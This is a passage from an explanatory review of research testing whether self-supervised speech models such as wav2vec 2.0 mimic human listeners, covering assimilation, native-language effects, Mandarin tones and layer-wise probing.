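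The activity copied from the p might also include traces of the other recording of "thim", because attention has already passed information between the p's frames and the rest of the recording by the time a feed-forward block acts. Splicing the same "thim" before both "packet" and "leaflet" would rule this out, and so would a control swap from a second unviable word, which should leave "thim" unchanged. In reviewing the method, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites advice to treat such results as evidence of a causal contribution under a particular setup rather than as a complete explanation of what a model does.

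### How close is the match with people?

Because a single speech sound had such a strong effect, Pouw and colleagues suggest looking for the same effect in human listeners. A 2003 Dutch experiment by Mitterer and Blomert points in that direction. They recorded people's brain activity while playing them "tuimbank" (for "tuinbank", a garden bench) and "tuimstoel" (for "tuinstoel", a garden chair). The b of "bank" could have caused the change from n to m, but the s of "stoel" could not, and the brain responses to the two words began to differ at the start of the second part. Pouw and colleagues propose playing people gradually longer pieces of the next word to see how much of it they need.

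The comparison of rates is weaker than the comparison of directions. The network may have compensated more than Darcy's listeners because it only had to transcribe, while they had to compare "clean" with "cleam", which may have drawn their attention to the difference. The network may also have relied more on familiar words than people do, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. For "rum" and "run", the measures differ even more, since people were measured by reaction time and the network by transcription.

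The paper's conclusion describes the network as one that, like people, "rarely compensates when the phonological context does not license assimilation", but the data support this only for the real words, where compensation was uncommon in any context. With non-words, the network compensated in two out of five unviable sentences. It would be more accurate to say that viable contexts raise the rate of compensation, and that the rate in unviable contexts depends heavily on the word.

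Pouw and colleagues suggest replicating the task of Darcy's listeners more closely by training a probe to detect whether a word such as "clean" occurs in a recording. This would also work on models trained without text, which produce no transcriptions to count.

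## Later tests and the case for speech models as cognitive models

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema set out their general argument for studying networks like wav2vec 2.0 in a four-page commentary with Paul Boersma, a linguist at the same university. They wrote it for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles together with short responses from other researchers. The commentary responds to Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that linguists can learn a good deal from text-based language models. It appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in volume 49 of the journal in 2026.

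### What text leaves out

De Heer Kloots and colleagues agree that neural networks can teach linguists something about human language, but they object to the focus on text. Written language is already divided into letters and words, while a listener has to find such units in a continuous stream of sound, so a text model solves a different problem from the one people solve.

Speech and text also differ in what is ambiguous. "Sun" and "son" look different but sound the same. The written question "Do you like coffee or tea?" can be a yes-or-no question or a request to choose, but in speech the intonation shows which is meant. De Heer Kloots and colleagues doubt that adding a speech recogniser or synthesiser to a text model solves the problem, because the text is still a bottleneck.

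Their main theoretical point is that networks trained only on speech can learn linguistic structure without built-in symbolic categories, and the l/r study supports this. Earlier network models of listening, such as McClelland and Elman's TRACE from 1986, had built-in units for phonemes and words. Even if a learner doesn't need such categories, people may learn differently from these networks and have them anyway.

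In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that linguists should also learn to love audio models, but deny that this radically undermines research on text. They point out that modern training text includes messages and web posts that come close to informal conversation, with emoji and other cues. This fairly answers the complaint that text is a poor record of how people talk, but it does not address the problem of finding units, since text messages are also made of letters and words.

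Several commentators in the same exchange also argue that a model can match human behaviour while computing it in a completely different way, so a match reveals little about the mental process. This objection applies equally to speech models. One commentator, Resnik, gives the example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks, because it would force them to question their assumptions about what catching prey requires. On this view, wav2vec 2.0 can be useful even where it differs from people, as long as researchers know where the differences are.

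### Training on other sounds first

De Heer Kloots and colleagues point to a shortcoming of training on speech alone. Networks pre-trained on music or environmental sounds were more human-like in two kinds of test. Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025) tested how well networks detect abstract patterns in sequences of tones or syllables. In *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants* (2024), Poli, Schatz and colleagues tested how a native language affects the perception of foreign sounds.

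At six to eight months, infants in Japanese-speaking families tell r from l about as well as American infants do. By ten to twelve months, the American infants have improved and the Japanese infants have got worse. Researchers have had trouble reproducing this decline in computer models, because the models begin with almost no ability to tell speech sounds apart and mostly improve with experience.

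Poli and colleagues therefore trained a network on 500 hours of ambient sound, such as animals, vehicles and rain, before training it on Japanese or English speech. They removed human voices and music from the ambient sound. In a second experiment, the initial training used speech in several languages instead. Networks that started out good at telling sounds apart fitted the infant data better.

In this study, training on ambient sound prepared the network to learn from speech but did not replace training on speech. When Millet and Dunbar trained networks on ambient sound alone, the networks predicted human responses less well than speech-trained networks, and even less well than a standard set of acoustic measurements that involves no learning. Poli and colleagues used a different type of network from wav2vec 2.0, one that predicts upcoming sound from past sound only, so their result may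 not hold for wav2vec 2.0. De Heer Kloots and colleagues take the findings as a hint that some of what prepares people for language comes from hearing in general.

### Does the training language matter?

Adults who grew up with Japanese often confuse the English r and l. If wav2vec 2.0 is a good model of a listener, it should have similar difficulties, depending on the language of its training data. Millet and Dunbar found instead that it developed a universal space for speech sounds, which counts against it as a model of a listener. Their finding rests on data from 259 French speakers and 280 English speakers, who heard three short recordings in each trial and chose which of the first two matched the third. The trials covered 662 pairs of speech sounds from six languages.

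To put a network through the same task, they calculated

$$\Delta = D(\text{other}, X) - D(\text{target}, X)$$

where $X$ is the third recording, the target is the one that contains the same speech sounds, and $D$ is the distance between two sequences of vectors after aligning them in time. The network is right if $\Delta$ is positive, and a larger value means that it separates the two sounds more clearly.

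Millet and Dunbar trained one copy of each network on French and another on English. For each pair of sounds, they subtracted the English copy's average $\Delta$ from the French copy's, and the English listeners' accuracy from the French listeners'. They then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was very weak for wav2vec 2.0, whereas a recogniser trained on phoneme labels showed a clear native-language effect.

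They also found that the self-supervised networks predicted which individual recordings people would find difficult, but were worse than the acoustic measurements, which involve no learning, at predicting which pairs of sounds were difficult overall.

Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities* that an average over hundreds of pairs can hide effects in particular pairs. They used probes that identified phonemes to compare the English pre-trained model with a version further pre-trained on 4,200 hours of Hindi. Like people, the models had a general advantage in their own language. In the best layer, the Hindi model was 10 percentage points more accurate on Hindi, and the English model was 3 points more accurate on English.

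The details looked much less human. Where English has only t and d, Hindi has eight consonants, which differ in three ways:

- in place, because the tongue touches either the teeth (dental) or a point further back (retroflex);
- in voicing, the difference between t and d;
- in aspiration, a puff of air after the consonant.

English speakers who learn Hindi struggle mainly with place and voicing, but both networks did well on these, with no gap between them. The native-language effect was largest on aspiration, which gives English listeners the least trouble. The Hindi model was 25 points ahead on aspiration in the best layer.

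Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the networks do not weigh acoustic cues as people do. Part of the mismatch may come from the test. English listeners seem to have trouble with place because they don't attend to the right cues, but a probe trained on labelled Hindi consonants can learn to use those cues. That could explain the high scores on place, but not the English model's poor performance on aspiration. The comparison was also uneven, because the Hindi model started out as the English model and so resembles a bilingual speaker.

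*What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) offers a reason why Millet and Dunbar found so little effect of the training language, while Rodriguez and colleagues found a general effect. De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with the English model and with one trained on 100,000 hours of speech in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch.

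Probes showed a clear advantage for the Dutch model in distinguishing Dutch speech sounds. The advantage was much less clear when the researchers compared distances between the vectors directly, a method closer to Millet and Dunbar's. They suggest this is probably because language-specific information takes up only a small part of each vector. A trained probe can pick out that part, while a distance calculated over the whole vector dilutes it.

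The Dutch model was also better at transcription. After all three models were fine-tuned on the same Dutch recordings, it got 10.4 percent of words wrong on a test of read speech, against 12.7 percent for the multilingual model and 21.5 percent for the English one. Its lead on conversational recordings may be partly because its training data included conversations and the other two models' data did not.

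### Mandarin tones

The most serious evidence against the idea that pre-training alone produces human-like context effects comes from Mandarin, which distinguishes words by pitch. "Ba" means "to take" when spoken with a low falling pitch (Tone 3) and "father" with a high falling pitch (Tone 4). Neighbouring syllables influence each other's pitch. After a syllable that ends high, Tone 3 starts higher than usual and sounds more like Tone 4. After a Tone 4, which ends low, another Tone 4 starts lower and sounds more like Tone 3.

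Listeners compensate for this. In a 2022 experiment, Zhang, Ding and Lee played people syllables from a 14-step continuum between the two tones. People reported Tone 3 more often after Tone 1 or Tone 2, which both end high, and Tone 4 more often after Tone 4. When they heard a syllable alone, their responses fell in between.

Kirby and colleagues adapted this experiment for wav2vec 2.0. A network gives the same output every time it receives the same recording, so they needed many different recordings to get variation. They took syllable pairs from 40 speakers and changed the pitch of the second syllable step by step, both with and without the first syllable present. This produced about 13,700 continua with some 192,000 sounds in total, whereas the l/r study had eight continua. They ran the sounds through a model pre-trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin and through a version fine-tuned on 178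 hours of transcribed speech.

The pre-trained model showed no compensation in any layer when measured by embedding similarity. Adding a first syllable changed the scores slightly, but the tone of that syllable made no difference. In the later layers of the fine-tuned model, ambiguous syllables did move toward Tone 3 after Tone 1. The shift was small compared with that of human listeners. Its pattern also differed, since Tone 2 had about the same effect as Tone 4 in the model but works like Tone 1 for listeners.

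Kirby and colleagues got a better result for syllables in context with probes trained on natural examples of the two tones. The probes showed some compensation in both models, and the closest match with people was in layer 8 of the fine-tuned model. For isolated syllables, responses should switch from one tone to the other at some point as the pitch changes, but the probes did not produce the expected curve at any layer of either model. With the fine-tuned model, they strongly favoured Tone 4 whatever the pitch.

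Kirby and colleagues take this as a sign that the network lacks a stable category for each tone that context then shifts. Its encoding of a tone seems to depend on having a wider context. They also give reasons for caution. The probes were trained on syllables inside whole utterances, so isolated syllables were a new kind of input. Tone 4 is the most frequent tone in Mandarin speech, which may have biased the network. Many speakers also end Tone 3 with a rise before a pause. The artificial syllables lacked this rise, though so did those in the human experiment.

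The finding of no compensation in the pre-trained model depends on how Kirby and colleagues measured it. They scored each continuum against its own reference vectors, so the scores would miss a shift that affected the whole continuum equally. The probes, which apply the same standard to every context, did detect an effect, but they were trained on labelled tones, so the effect may come partly from the labels. Embedding similarity can still detect context effects, since it found one for l and r in a pre-trained model.

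The l/r result can still be right even if the pre-trained model does not compensate for tone, because the l/r result concerns phonotactics and tone compensation concerns coarticulation. Listeners who compensate for tone correct for the physical effect of one syllable on the next. Mandarin allows both Tone 3 and Tone 4 after each of the preceding tones in the experiment, so a network cannot use rules about permitted sequences to predict which of the two will follow.

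The tone result is slight evidence against a purely acoustic explanation of the l/r bias. If networks learned in pre-training to correct for the physical influence of neighbouring sounds in general, they should have done so for tones too. But Kirby and colleagues suggest that tones could be harder because pitch also depends on the speaker's range, the intonation of the sentence and the consonants nearby, so the previous tone is only one of many possible causes of what the network receives. The difference between l and r probably varies less.

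The results conflict more directly with the broader idea that predicting hidden speech is enough to produce every kind of human-like context effect. Place assimilation is a closer parallel to tone than the l/r experiment, and there too the evidence was stronger for the fine-tuned model. Kirby and colleagues conclude that, at least for tones, networks probably need some further kind of learning that encourages stable categories. They plan to add interchange interventions and to test non-speech sounds as context.

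### Readable structure and human-like perception

Pre-training does teach networks a great deal about speech. In a 2026 study of Dutch, de Heer Kloots and colleagues tracked how this knowledge develops by training six networks on the same 831 hours of recordings and saving copies during training. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models. The other four were versions of HuBERT, which has the same architecture but learns to predict a cluster label for each hidden frame. Two of these used clusters of simple acoustic features, and the other two used clusters of the inner vectors of a first-round HuBERT.

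They measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics, speech sounds and syllables to word forms, word meaning and grammar. In wav2vec 2.0, acoustics, speech sounds and syllables peaked one after another in the earlier layers, and most information about words and grammar peaked in layer 7 of 12. The scores then fell toward the final layers, which specialise in the acoustic training task. In the second-round HuBERT models, information about speech sounds, syllables and word forms stayed strong up to the last layer, while meaning and grammar peaked earlier. The order in which these structures peak therefore depends on what a network is trained to predict, and does not always run from sound to meaning.

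During training, acoustic scores rose steeply in the first 10,000 steps and then levelled off. Most of the linguistic scores began to exceed those of a network trained on non-speech sounds at around the same point. Scores for word classes such as noun and verb did so at about 25,000 steps, and scores for sentence structure at about 50,000. When de Heer Kloots and colleagues doubled the training to 200,000 steps, only the scores for sentence structure improved consistently.

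This looks like a child's progress from sounds to words to sentences, but they interpret it cautiously. Grammar may come last only because it involves longer stretches of speech, and some information about meaning appeared before word forms did. They suggest suppressing word forms during training to see whether a network can still learn grammar without them. The test recordings all came from one male audiobook reader, and they did not test whether training on a language other than Dutch would give the same results.

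These scores measure what information a researcher can read from a network's vectors, not how the network would categorise an ambiguous or altered sound. Human listeners also fail to hear some differences that are present in the signal. In the Hindi study, for example, probes could easily separate dental from retroflex consonants in the English model's vectors, while English listeners find the same distinction hard. A network that kept every distinction readable would do well in such a study and still be a poor model of a listener.

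Knowledge of words raises the same issue. Word forms are easy to decode from the middle layers, but Dawid's bachelor's thesis found only a slight effect of real words in the last layer. The boundary between "d" and "t" shifted by only about 0.7 of a step between a "dash"–"tash" and a "task"–"dask" continuum. The thesis used just these two continua, from a single speaker, so the result is weak evidence either way.

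Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026), in *Under the hood*, found a clearer advantage for real words in a study of phonemic restoration, people's tendency to hear a speech sound that noise has replaced. They damaged single sounds in recordings, and probes on wav2vec 2.0 identified the features of the target sounds more accurately in real words than in invented ones. A damaged sound may give the network less information than a step on a t–d continuum does, which would let familiar words have more influence.
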